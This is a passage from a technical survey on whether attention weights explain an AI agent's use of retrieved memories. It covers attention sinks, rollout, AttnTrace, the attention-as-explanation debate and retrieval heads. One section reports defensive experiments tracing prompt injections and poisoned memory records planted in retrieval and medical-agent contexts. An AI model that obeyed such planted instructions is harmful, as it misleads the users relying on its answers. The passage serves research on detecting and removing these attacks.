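where $K$ is the number of heads and $W^{(h)}$ turns what head $h$ copied into a number. If $W^{(h)} v^{(h)}_t = 0$, token $t$ contributes nothing through that head, however large its weight. If the product is negative, more attention to the token pushes the review towards "negative". In one of their examples, both attention and a removal method gave the word "questionable" a high score, but only the removal method showed that it counted against a positive label.

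Their analysis also covers LIME, the removal method on which ContextCite builds, which replaces random words with a placeholder. For long documents, they show that a word's LIME score is approximately proportional to

$$\sum_{h} W^{(h)}\left(\alpha^{(h)}_t v^{(h)}_t - \alpha^{(h)}_{\varnothing} v^{(h)}_{\varnothing}\right)$$

where $\varnothing$ marks the placeholder in the same position. The score compares the word with its replacement, so a word that matters can score near zero if the placeholder happens to contribute about as much. An investigator who replaces memory A with a supposedly neutral memory has the same problem. The formula holds for one layer without the feed-forward step that follows attention in a full transformer, so it can show that attention weights may mislead, but not how often they do so in a large model.

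### Attention sinks

The first token in the refund example is an attention sink. Sinks are useful to a model partly because softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to that head. The weight has to go somewhere, and it does little harm on a token with a very short copied vector. Clark and colleagues suggested in 2019 that BERT's heads attend to separators for this reason, and reported that changing those weights did not affect BERT's predictions. The short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues measured support this account.

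Dropping the first token and rescaling the remaining weights makes them easier to read, but it can distort averages across heads. Within the first head, A, B and C get 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and their ranking doesn't change. Suppose a second head is almost idle, with 0.98 on the first token and 0.02 on C. The raw weights of the two heads average 0.075 for A and 0.035 for C. Rescaling raises C's weight in the second head to 1, so the averages become 0.25 for A and 0.58 for C. An operator who discounts sinks should remove them without rescaling each head, or weight by vector length.

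It is also unclear which tokens to remove. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, observed that attention to a passage tends to concentrate on a few tokens, such as full stops. They suspect that the model uses these tokens to collect information about the sentence. If so, a full stop at the end of memory A may carry much of A's lesson, and discarding it as a sink would discard evidence that the model read A. Full stops contributed little in BERT, but this may not hold for newer models that read only from left to right. The length of the copied vectors would help distinguish an empty sink from a token that summarises a memory.

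### Heads, layers and mixing

BERT-base, which Kobayashi and colleagues used, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and therefore 144 weights for every pair of tokens. Larger models have many more. Most investigators average over heads or take the maximum, and the two methods can produce different rankings. If one head gives C a weight of 0.60, the other eleven give it 0.01, and all twelve give A 0.08, then A has the higher average (0.08 against 0.06) but C has the higher maximum (0.60 against 0.08). The alternative is to use only heads known to retrieve information.

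The feed-forward step, in which a layer transforms each position's vector separately, can amplify or suppress what a head copied from memory A. That layer's attention weights don't reflect either effect.

A more basic problem is that the layers mix information from different tokens. In the first layer, the vector at C's position describes C's own token. But C comes after A and B in the prompt, so each layer can copy information from them into C's position. A late-layer weight on C shows that the head read from that position, but the information there may include A's lesson about five-star ratings. The positions of the customer's message and anything else after the memories can also hold information copied from them.

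Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to follow information back through the layers. It averages the heads in each layer $l$ into one table of weights $A^{(l)}$, where row $i$ holds the weights at position $i$. It then mixes this table in equal parts with the identity matrix $I$, because each position also keeps its own vector from the layer before, and multiplies the layers together:

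$$R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)}, \qquad \hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

The entry of $R$ for the action's position and memory A is the sum of the contributions from all routes between them. Suppose the attention weight from the action's position to C is 0.05 in one layer, and the weight from C's position to A is 0.40 in the layer before. With both weights halved, this route adds 0.025 × 0.20 = 0.005 to A's score.

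Rollout tracks how attention mixes information between positions across layers, but it still leaves out the contents of the copied vectors and the feed-forward steps. It also gives attention and the old vector equal weight by convention, although a head's actual output may be much longer or shorter than the vector it is added to.

Attention sinks make rollout less reliable. In a model that reads from left to right, the first token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. If every other position gives the first token a weight of 0.70, rollout moves 35% of the remaining share to that token at every layer. After ten layers, only 0.65¹⁰, or about 1.3%, is left for the rest of the prompt. Memories can still be ranked by their shares of this remainder, but small errors in the method's assumptions could easily reverse the ranking.

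### Averaging the strongest weights over sampled contexts

Duplicated memories are a problem for attention too, though less than for leave-one-out. If the retriever returned a second copy of A with the same score, attention would split the credit between them. Each copy would get a weight of 3/23, or 0.13, instead of 0.15, for a total of 0.26. But with enough copies, each one's share may fall below that of an irrelevant memory. If $m$ tokens have identical keys, none of them can receive more than $1/m$ of a head's attention, and Wang and colleagues prove a looser limit for keys that are merely similar. They also tested this on a set of questions with planted false passages, at a fixed context length. The largest weight on any token in those passages fell as the number of passages grew, on average over questions and layers.

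Their method, AttnTrace, makes two changes to plain averaging. It scores a text by the average weight of its $K$ strongest tokens, instead of all of them. It also repeats the measurement on random subsets of the context, so that competing texts are less often present together. The response stays fixed throughout. Writing $\bar\alpha_j$ for token $j$'s weight averaged over every head, every layer and every token of the response, text $i$ gets the score

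$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b\,:\,i \in S_b} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j \in \mathrm{top}_K(i)} \bar\alpha_j(S_b)$$

where $S_1, \dots, S_B$ are the subsets. The defaults are $K = 5$ and 30 subsets, each with 40% of the texts. The formula divides by the total number of subsets, so a text that happens to be drawn 15 times scores 25% higher than an equally influential one drawn 12 times.

Wang and colleagues tested AttnTrace on attacks in which someone plants text to make a model give a wrong answer. In one test, each question came with 50 retrieved passages, and the attack had added five false ones to the database. In another, a long document contained five inserted copies of an instruction to give a wrong answer. Each method used Llama-3.1-8B and flagged five texts. The percentages are the share of flagged texts that were malicious.

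| Method | False passages (HotpotQA) | Injected instructions (MuSiQue) | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, plain average | 75% | 77% | 0.8 and 2.1 |
| AttnTrace | 95% | 99% | 8.1 and 21.7 |
| Each text alone | 77% | 94% | 2.1 and 4.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 27% | 17% | 27.1 and 192.1 |
| ContextCite | 74% | 72% | 170.2 and 410.7 |
| Shapley values, estimated | 75% | 68% | 145.5 and 455.9 |

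AttnTrace did best on both tests, and even plain attention did far better than leave-one-out. But the comparison favours methods that split credit, because all five planted texts count as correct answers even if one would have been enough. Testing each text alone was faster than AttnTrace and did almost as well on the injected instructions.

AttnTrace also handled pairs of texts that work only together, which a test of each memory alone can miss. In each pair, one text gave a true claim from Wikipedia and a false one from an entertainment magazine, and the other told the model to trust the magazine. AttnTrace flagged 99% of these texts.

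Wang and colleagues also checked the results by deleting the five flagged texts, which cut the attack's success rate from 77% to 1% on the long documents with three copies of the instruction. They ran a similar test on an agent that answers questions about medical records, planting three malicious records in its memory and retrieving 50 records per query. They report that AttnTrace found the planted records with high precision and that the attack stopped working once those records were removed. These results are good evidence that the flagged group mattered, but weaker evidence of how much each record in it contributed.

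The method also worked on answers from models whose weights are secret. For GPT-5, Llama-3.1-8B processed the prompt and GPT-5's answer, and its attention identified 92% of the injected texts. Deleting the flagged texts reduced the attack's success rate from 60% to zero. This is useful to an operator with a commercial agent, but Llama's attention weights only show which texts Llama attends to when it processes the answer. They don't show what happened inside GPT-5. A planted instruction that contains the question and the wrong answer is easy to match to the output. Memories A and B, which only report that refunds went well, would be harder to match.

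AttnTrace also needs adjusting for small sets of memories. With three memories, a 40% sample rounds down to one, so no two memories ever appear together in a sample.

### Choices that can change the ranking

Memory records vary far more in length than the passages in these tests. Suppose a prompt contains a raw experience of 400 tokens and a condensed experience of 20 tokens, and one head gives them total weights of 0.12 and 0.04. The raw experience gets three times as much attention in total, but the condensed one gets almost seven times as much per token (0.002 against 0.0003). If the five tokens with the highest weights average 0.006 in the raw experience and 0.005 in the condensed one, AttnTrace's rule scores the two almost equally.

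The total comes closer to measuring how much of the head's attention went to a record, and the average to measuring how much went to each of its tokens. Scoring a record by its highest-weighted tokens avoids diluting one important line in a long record, but a long record is also more likely to contain a few tokens with high weights by chance. The attention baseline in the ContextCite paper used totals, while the plain average in the table above is per token, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

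Prompt length also matters, because the weights in a head sum to 1. One correction divides a memory's total weight by its share of the prompt. A 100-token memory makes up 5% of a 2,000-token prompt, so a total weight of 0.10 is twice what uniform attention would give it. In an 8,000-token prompt, the same memory makes up 1.25%, so a total weight of 0.05 is four times the uniform level, even though the raw weight is half as large. The correction helps with comparisons between prompts, but within one prompt it ranks memories exactly as the per-token average does.

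A memory's position can change its weight even when its text stays the same. The classifier that Lopardo and colleagues analyse, for example, adds a position code to each token's vector, so the same word has a different key in a different place. To check for this, an operator can swap memories A and C, keep the refund command fixed, and measure again. If the high weight stays in the first slot instead of moving with A's text, it reflects the order of the list more than the lesson. Averaging the weight over several orders reduces the problem, but some of those prompts might have led the agent to a different action.

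Finally, the operator has to choose which token of the action to measure attention from. A refund command contains tokens that select the tool, tokens that copy the order number, and punctuation. Only the tokens that select the tool determine whether the agent uses the refund tool or the tracking tool. A head that copies the order number will attend strongly to the customer's message, and averaging over the whole command mixes that attention with the attention from the tool-selecting tokens.

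The position is also easy to get wrong by one. A model chooses each token using the vector at the previous position, so the attention weights used to choose a command's first token are at the last position before the command. The AttnTrace formula averages over the positions of the response tokens, so it leaves out that position. This hardly matters in a long answer, but the first token or two of an agent's command may determine which tool it uses. If every command begins with the same bracket or keyword, the choice of tool comes a little later, and the operator should measure from the position just before the tool names diverge.

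### More attention to memories, with opposite results

Even a careful measurement of how much attention memories receive doesn't show whether they help. *Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared eleven ways of storing memories and varied how many entries the model retrieved. The experiments used LoCoMo, a set of 1,986 questions about long conversations, and ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent carries out tasks such as finding and moving an object. In ALFWorld, the agent's memory started with records of 100 successful and 100 failed attempts.

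To see how retrieval affected attention, they summed the weights from the model's response tokens over the heads in the upper half of the layers and divided the prompt into four regions: the retrieved memories, the task context, the standing instructions, and the final question or request for an action. In the household, the task context includes what the agent currently sees and the actions it may take.

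| Task | Attention to retrieved memories | Attention to task context | Success with more memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation questions | 0.05 → 0.66 | 0.34 → 0.10 | Rose |
| Household tasks | 0.34 → 0.44 | 0.19 → 0.17 | Fell |

On the conversation questions, all four storage methods compared scored higher with 20 entries than with one. On the household tasks, four of five methods did worse with five entries than with one. The best of them, which stores condensed experiences, lost about seven percentage points. Two methods that retrieve raw experiences fell below the 22.4% success rate of an agent with no memory.

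Huang and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in where the useful information is. The answer to a question about a conversation is in the retrieved text, so attending to that text helps, but a household agent needs to attend to the room it is in. This is plausible, but the household figures support it only weakly. Attention to the task context fell by only 0.02, so most of the 0.10 that the memories gained came from the instructions and the request for an action. The attention weights also come from a different model (Qwen3-8B) than the household success rates (Qwen3-32B). Huang and colleagues call the attention results consistent with the drop in success, and do not claim to have tested the explanation.

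Some of the shift also occurs because five memories take up more of the prompt than one. Their total share of attention would rise even if the model attended to every token equally. In the household, the single memory received 0.34 of the attention, while five memories averaged 0.09 each, or about 0.45 in total.

The content of the extra memories could also explain the drop in success. Entries further down the retriever's list tend to be less relevant, and in the household some of them record failed attempts. The agent may do worse because it follows these bad examples, even if it attends to the room as much as before. Replacing the extra memories with irrelevant text of the same length would help separate the two explanations. Crowding would be the more likely cause if success fell just as far, and the memories' content if it recovered.

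## The dispute over attention as explanation

In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, more attention to memories did not always mean more success. This result leaves open whether the most attended memories influenced what the agent did. Researchers have argued over a more general version of this question since 2019, when three papers asked whether the words a text classifier attends to are the words that determine its prediction.

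Most of the classifiers in those papers were recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and produce a vector for each position. A single attention layer then gives each position a weight, and a final layer turns the weighted sum of the vectors into a prediction, such as whether a film review is positive. The usual network, a BiLSTM, processes the text in both directions before the attention layer, so the vector at the word "waste" can hold information about every other word in the review.

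### Agreement with gradients and removals

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that attention weights faithfully explain a prediction only if they agree with other measures of a word's importance and if different weights would lead to a different prediction. They trained models on seven binary classification tasks, on question answering, and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

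For the first test, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient (how strongly a tiny change to the word would move the prediction) and by leave-one-out. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a τ of 0.40 means they agree on 70% of pairs. The table gives averages for five of the tasks, with a range where the two classes differ.

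| Task | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, no mixing of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Short stories, two facts needed (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

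The last column shows results for a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Attention agrees with gradients much better in this model, so the weaker agreement in the BiLSTM seems to come from the way it mixes information between words.

Some of the agreement in the simpler model is built into the measurement, though. Lopardo and colleagues derive the gradient for their one-layer classifier. With a single head, and with $\bar v = \sum_s \alpha_s v_s$ for the weighted average of the values, it is

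$$\nabla_{x_t} f = \alpha_t\left[\,W_V^\top W^\top + \frac{W(v_t - \bar v)}{\sqrt{d}}\,W_K^\top q\,\right]$$

The first term is the effect of changing what the head copies from token $t$, and the second is the effect of changing how much attention the token receives. The attention weight $\alpha_t$ multiplies both. Jain and Wallace held attention fixed when they computed gradients, which removes the second term and leaves the same vector for every token, scaled by that token's weight. Their simpler model is close to this case. But leave-one-out does not hold attention fixed, and it also agreed with attention much better in the simpler model, by about 0.375 on average. Lopardo and colleagues warn that the link between attention and gradients may not hold in deeper models.

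A low τ shows that two rankings differ, but not which one is wrong. Neely and colleagues, as cited in Chaszczewicz (2023), *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, object that judging a method by its agreement with another assumes that the other is nearly ideal. They found little correlation among a range of methods. Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients or leave-one-out as the truth either, but they report that these two agree with each other much better than attention agrees with leave-one-out, by more than 0.2 on average, except on the sentence-pair task.

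That reply has some merit, but two methods can also agree because they miss the same thing. Gradients and leave-one-out both measure the effect of changing one word while the rest stay the same, so both can miss redundancy. In the refund case, the attention weights for A, B and C are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and deleting each one alone changes the probability of the refund by 0.06, 0.05 and 0.02. Both methods rank A first, B second and C third, but neither shows that deleting A and B together lowers the probability by 0.70.

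Irrelevant words can also lower τ, because their ranking is close to random. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares integrated gradients, a more elaborate gradient method, with the effects of ablation in two current models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. On ten randomly chosen responses per model, the correlation was lower when the comparison included every token, probably because most tokens had low scores and added noise. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this problem but doubt that it explains their results, since noise should have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out just as much.

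Whether disagreement with another measure counts against attention depends on what the attention weights are taken to show. An operator might take memory A's high weight to mean that the agent would have acted differently without A. Leave-one-out tests this directly by removing A, and if the action does not change, the operator was wrong. That result does not refute the weaker claim that the model read A. Disagreement with gradients is less decisive, because a gradient is also only an estimate of what a real change would do.

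### Other weights, same prediction

In the second test, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times, kept the vectors unchanged, and recorded the median change in the output. Many predictions hardly changed, including some where one word had held most of the attention. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, the weights they found were close to the greatest possible distance from the originals.

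Their main example is a negative film review that the model scored 0.01, where 1 is positive. The original weights highlight the word "waste", and the adversarial weights highlight "was" without changing the score. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction.

A single successful search for alternative weights is weak evidence against the original ones, however. Suppose an experimenter swaps the attention weights of memories A and B. Both contain the same lesson, so the head copies nearly the same thing and the agent still issues the refund. The swap proves that the agent didn't need to attend to A in particular, but the original weights still accurately record where the head read from. One of Jain and Wallace's question-answering examples is similar. In the story, John travelled to the garden and Sandra travelled to the garden, and the question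 is where Sandra is. Moving the attention from the second "garden" to the first leaves the answer almost unchanged, as expected when the answer is the same word in both places.

Random shuffles of the attention weights are better evidence, because they are not selected to keep the output unchanged. If nearly every shuffle gives the same prediction, the placement of attention made little difference on that text. However, when the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1, a small change in it can reflect a larger effect. In the film review, the median shuffle moved the score by 0.006. A rise from 0.010 to 0.016 changes the log-odds by almost 0.5.

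The result did not hold when the model predicted that a patient had diabetes. Shuffling the weights then changed the prediction a great deal, and very different weights that gave the same output were hard to find. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in the hospital notes are close to conclusive for that diagnosis, so the model has to attend to them. An agent's prompt might contain a similarly decisive memory, such as the only record of a customer's account number. When several memories repeat the same lesson, the case is more like the film review, where different weights can produce the same output.

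### Erasing the most attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, held attention weights to an easier standard. They ignored how earlier layers mix the inputs and tested only whether the weights show which inputs to the attention layer matter. To erase an input, they set its weight to zero, scaled up the other weights to sum to 1 again, and ran the final layer. Their models sorted Yahoo questions by topic and predicted the star ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Some models attended to individual words, and others attended to words within each sentence and then to whole sentences.

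They first erased the item with the highest attention weight and compared the effect with that of erasing a random item. Erasing the top item almost always had the larger effect. In the rare exceptions, the two items tended to have similar weights and similar effects. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) says that removing low-attention tokens in this study "sometimes caused catastrophic failures", but these single-item results don't support that claim.

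In Serrano and Smith's tests, erasing the item with the highest attention weight often affected the model's output little more than erasing a random item, even when their weights differed by 0.4. In the recurrent models that attend to sentences, neither erasure changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of cases, although these models usually had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. Serrano and Smith think this is partly because the evidence is spread out. For example, a question about sports may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic, so erasing one leaves the others.

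They therefore erased items in ranked order, from the top, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. Ranking by attention weight often beat a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the predicted class's probability usually did better than both. This comparison covered 16 models that mix information between words. In every model, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did.

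The gradient does better partly because it is signed, so it ranks items that support the prediction first and items that oppose it last, whereas attention weights are never negative. If memory C recommends the tracking tool and receives a lot of attention, erasing C early makes the refund more likely and delays the flip. The experiment therefore shows that attention is a poor guide to what supports a decision, but it provides less evidence about whether the attended items influenced the decision in either direction. Serrano and Smith say that this looser definition of importance would need a different test.

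In recurrent models that attend to words, the prediction also often did not change until most of the words had been erased, whichever ranking set the order. Predictions changed sooner in models whose vectors combined only neighbouring words, and much sooner in models that did not combine words at all. In that last group, attention was generally as good a guide as gradients, or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's results for their simpler model, and it suggests that the problem lies less in the softmax weights than in the assumption that each position still represents its own word.

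### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but disputed the experiment with substitute weights. They pointed out that a trained model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with the rest of the model, and overwriting the weights cuts that connection. The substitute weights might be ones that no trained model would produce. Searching for them separately for each text also leaves too much freedom, because an average film review has 179 tokens, and many different weightings of 179 numbers give the same total.

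Grimsley and colleagues went further in 2020, arguing that attention can't be a causal explanation at all because nobody can change it without changing other parts of the network. That seems too strict. An experimenter who overwrites a head's attention weights can hold fixed everything computed before them, and the changes that follow are the effect the experimenter wants to measure.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention by training the same recurrent model with its attention frozen so that every position got an equal weight. On the two news tasks, this barely reduced the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1 (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other). They dropped those tasks, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also retrained the model from eight different random starting points. On a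 set of short film reviews (SST), the attention weights were similar each time. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely even without an adversary, so the large distances that Jain and Wallace found there are less surprising.

Their fairer adversary is a whole model. They trained a second network across the entire dataset to give the same predictions as the first while attending to different places. For each text it minimises

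$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where TVD is the distance between the two models' predictions, KL measures how far their attention weights differ, and $\lambda$ sets how much the difference in attention counts. The table shows the results for adversaries whose attention differs from the original by at least 0.4 on a scale (Jensen–Shannon divergence) that ends at 0.69.

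| Task | Original attention (F1) | Equal weights (F1) | Adversary (F1) | Difference in attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.41 |
| Anaemia type | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.48 |
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.51 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.41 |

These results support Jain and Wallace more than the paper's title suggests. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that a model can attend to quite different words and classify texts just as well. They add that searching text by text makes this look easier than it is, because on most tasks their adversary imitated the original model's predictions less accurately than that search did for the same difference in attention.

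Their last experiment passes the weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. This model learns what each word contributes, but combines the words using the weights it is given.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia type | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
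| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights helped the simple model more than the weights it learned for itself, while the adversary's weights hurt its performance on two tasks. Trained attention evidently picks out words that are informative by themselves, but this doesn't establish that the recurrent model relied on those words. The IMDB adversary used here scored 0.905 with the same weights that left the simple model at 0.700. The adversary could presumably attend to an uninformative word because its vector at that position already encoded the sentiment of the whole review. Its weights would then accurately show which positions it read but be misleading about which words mattered. The original model may have read some of its positions in the same way.

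### An explanation and the explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter's most quoted point is that attention is meant to provide "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", so finding a second set of weights that would also account for a prediction doesn't make the first set false.

In the refund case, memory A and memory B can each be *an* explanation of the agent's action, because either is nearly enough to produce the refund. Calling A *the* explanation means that there would have been no refund without A, which is false. Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights refute only claims that a memory is *the* explanation. Jain and Wallace accept that several plausible explanations may exist, and in that case they would want a model to highlight all of them. Attention can sometimes do this, since a head can divide its weight between A and B, whereas leave-one-out gives both a score near zero.

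Wiegreffe and Pinter also defend attention with a weaker argument. They note that some definitions require an explanation only to be plausible, and under those, rival explanations are no objection. Such a definition may suit a tool that shows users where to look in a long document, but it doesn't help an operator who wants to know why the agent issued a refund. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that under a stricter definition, which requires attention to show how inputs lead to outputs, it is fair to ask whether other weights would give the same prediction.

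Researchers still rely on the distinction. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses attention to highlight the sentences in a court case that led a model to predict a law. It cites the argument that attention gives partial transparency, then removes the most attended sentences to see whether the prediction changes. This check is sensible because the causal evidence comes from the removal, and attention is used only to select the sentences. But it can miss influential sentences that receive little attention.

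### Choosing a method for the question

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why researchers were testing attention as an explanation at all. In most of the papers in the dispute, the goal was to identify which input words were responsible for a prediction, for a developer who cares about faithfulness more than plausibility. Saliency methods are designed for that purpose. Bastings and Filippova count among them gradients, methods that pass credit backwards through the network layer by layer, and occlusion, a form of leave-one-out. All of these take into account the whole computation from the input words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes only one step in the middle.

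A second argument for their position, which matters more for agents than for classifiers, is that a language model computes its attention weights before the software picks the next token. If the probabilities are 0.5 for the refund tool and 0.4 for the tracking tool, the weights at that position are the same whichever tool the software picks, so they can't explain why this run used the refund tool instead of the tracking tool. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which trains a predictor of removal effects from attention weights, lists this among its limitations: a model that is undecided between "cat" and "dog" probably attends to whatever is relevant to either. A gradient or a removal test can be computed for the refund tool alone, and would give different results for the tracking tool.

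Attention weights take less computation than gradients, which need a second, backward pass through the model, but Bastings and Filippova still consider that pass to take very little. The gap may be smaller now because fast implementations of attention don't store the weights, so an investigator has to compute them again.

Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that a method designed to answer a question can still give the wrong answer. Removing words can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, some saliency methods have given unreliable results, and one score per word can't express how words work together. They also note that attention has other uses, such as finding out what particular heads do and helping people finish a task faster. But developers can train a model so that its attention weights don't show what it relies on.

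Vashishth and colleagues objected in 2019 that classifying a single text was the wrong test, because attention matters little there. Random attention weights hardly affect such a classifier, but equal weights badly damage a translation system. Even in translation, Ding and colleagues found that saliency methods matched words to their translations better than attention did. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) concludes that researchers must be extremely careful when they draw conclusions from attention patterns, but that the patterns can still help diagnose a model that focuses on the wrong part of its input. Bibal and colleagues reviewed the dispute in 2022 and found that whether attention explains a model's output depends heavily on the task.

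### From classifiers to agents

Attention is both more important and harder to interpret in an agent's language model than in these classifiers. A recurrent classifier can carry information from word to word as it reads the text, without any attention. In a transformer, information from a memory can reach the action only through attention, so if every head in every layer gives memory A a tiny weight and the vectors copied from A are short, that is reasonable evidence that the model made little use of A. A high weight in some head is weaker evidence that the model used A.

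A transformer therefore needs attention as a whole, but it may not need the particular pattern in any one layer. Lopardo and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues, who found that transformers that learned to process nested brackets could be highly accurate even when a single layer's attention pattern was almost random. They also cite Li and colleagues, who found that a transformer learning which words belong to the same topic did nearly as well with equal attention weights, because other parts of the model compensated. An operator who looks at one layer of the refund agent could easily be looking at a pattern the model does not need.

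Serrano and Smith's results got worse as the vectors combined more words, and a transformer with 32 layers combines them 32 times. Their test counts how many erasures it takes to flip a decision. As they acknowledge, this works less well on generated text, because almost any change might alter the next word. The change in the log-probability of the refund is a better measure.

Some recent results on language models are more favourable to attention. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) gave five models prompts with several examples, each labelled with a score, much as memory A comes with its five-star rating. Higher-scored examples received more attention. Averaged over layers, the rank correlation between score and attention ranged from 0.29 (Qwen3-4B) to 0.43 (Llama3-70B), and it reached 0.71 in one late layer of Llama3-70B. So a model's attention can track the score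 attached to a record, but the correlation doesn't show that the highly attended examples changed what the model wrote.

Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, compared attention with behavior using repeated words. They tested 15 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Seven were base models, which have learned only to continue text, and eight were instruct models, which were trained further to follow instructions. In one experiment, a model classified 182 nouns as living or nonliving. Each noun appeared four times, with other nouns in between, and the model's earlier answers stayed in the prompt. Priming is how much the repetition raised the model's preference for the correct answer, measured as a difference in log-probabilities.

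Ren and Wang then measured attention from the last token to earlier occurrences of the noun, averaged over the heads in each layer. In base models, more attention was associated with more priming. In instruct models, the correlation stayed between -0.12 and 0.12 and was never statistically significant. To test whether the attention had a causal effect, they ranked individual heads by how well their attention to earlier occurrences predicted priming, and switched off the top ten.

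| Model | Priming, all heads on | Top ten heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 6.89 | 2.62 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 2.05 | 1.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 5.52 | 1.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruct | 2.31 | 2.14 |

Switching off random heads in the base models reduced priming only slightly, to 6.12 and 5.21, which is good causal evidence that the selected heads mattered in those models. The selected heads hardly mattered in the instruct models. Ren and Wang conclude that instruct models still look up earlier occurrences, but that later processing determines whether the result affects the answer. This is an important caution for agents, which usually run on models trained to follow instructions.

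Some attention heads must carry the priming in instruct models, because the earlier trials can influence the new answer only through attention. The measurement may have missed this influence because it counted attention to the earlier nouns but not to the answers written after them. When Ren and Wang replaced those answers with dots, priming in base models fell to about 15% of its usual size, and in seven of the eight instruct models it turned negative. Averaging over heads could also hide a few that matter, and ranking heads by attention would not find them if attention barely correlates with priming. Instruct models also show less priming, which leaves less variation for any signal to predict.

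Repeated nouns are also much simpler than retrieved memories, and none of these models was acting as an agent. But an operator who measured only attention to memory A's own tokens, averaged over all heads, would be using the same kind of measurement that failed here.

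## Attention heads that retrieve from context

Averaging attention over all heads can hide the few that carry information from a memory to the action. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so the average mixes 1,024 heads, most of which have other functions. Researchers have looked for these few heads by finding those that copy text into the output, by finding those that attend to the text a question is about, and by fitting a weight to each head so that the weighted attention predicts the effect of removing text.

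### Heads that copy

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, introduced the term "retrieval head". They hid a short sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence answers, a setup known as the needle-in-a-haystack test. A head copies a token if, as the model writes that token, the head's largest attention weight falls on the same token in the hidden sentence. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the sentence and $g_h$ is the set that head $h$ copied, the head's score is

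$$\mathrm{Copy}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head's retrieval score is the share of the target tokens it copies from the context, so a head that copies nine of ten scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model and counted any head with an average above 0.1 as a retrieval head. In models from four families, 3% to 6% of heads qualified, while 45% to 73% never copied anything.

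The copy score shows only that a head attended to a token and that the model then wrote it. To test whether the heads contribute to the output, Wu and colleagues masked them, or switched them off. With the top 50 heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the test. Masking the same number of random heads lowered scores much less. The failures got worse as more retrieval heads were masked. In one example, the hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park. A model with some of its retrieval heads masked mentioned the sandwich but left out the park, and with all of them masked, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge.

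Some unmasked models also failed, and their retrieval heads behaved differently depending on the error. When a model took its answer from the wrong part of the text, these heads were active but attended to that part. When a model made up an answer, they mostly attended to the first token, an attention sink. An operator could use this difference to tell whether an agent retrieved the wrong memory from its prompt or retrieved none.

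But a memory can guide an action without the agent quoting it. In the refund case, a head that carried memory A's lesson to the command might copy no tokens, because the command is little more than a tool name and the customer's order number. A lesson that warns against an action is an even clearer case, because it works by keeping tokens out of the output.

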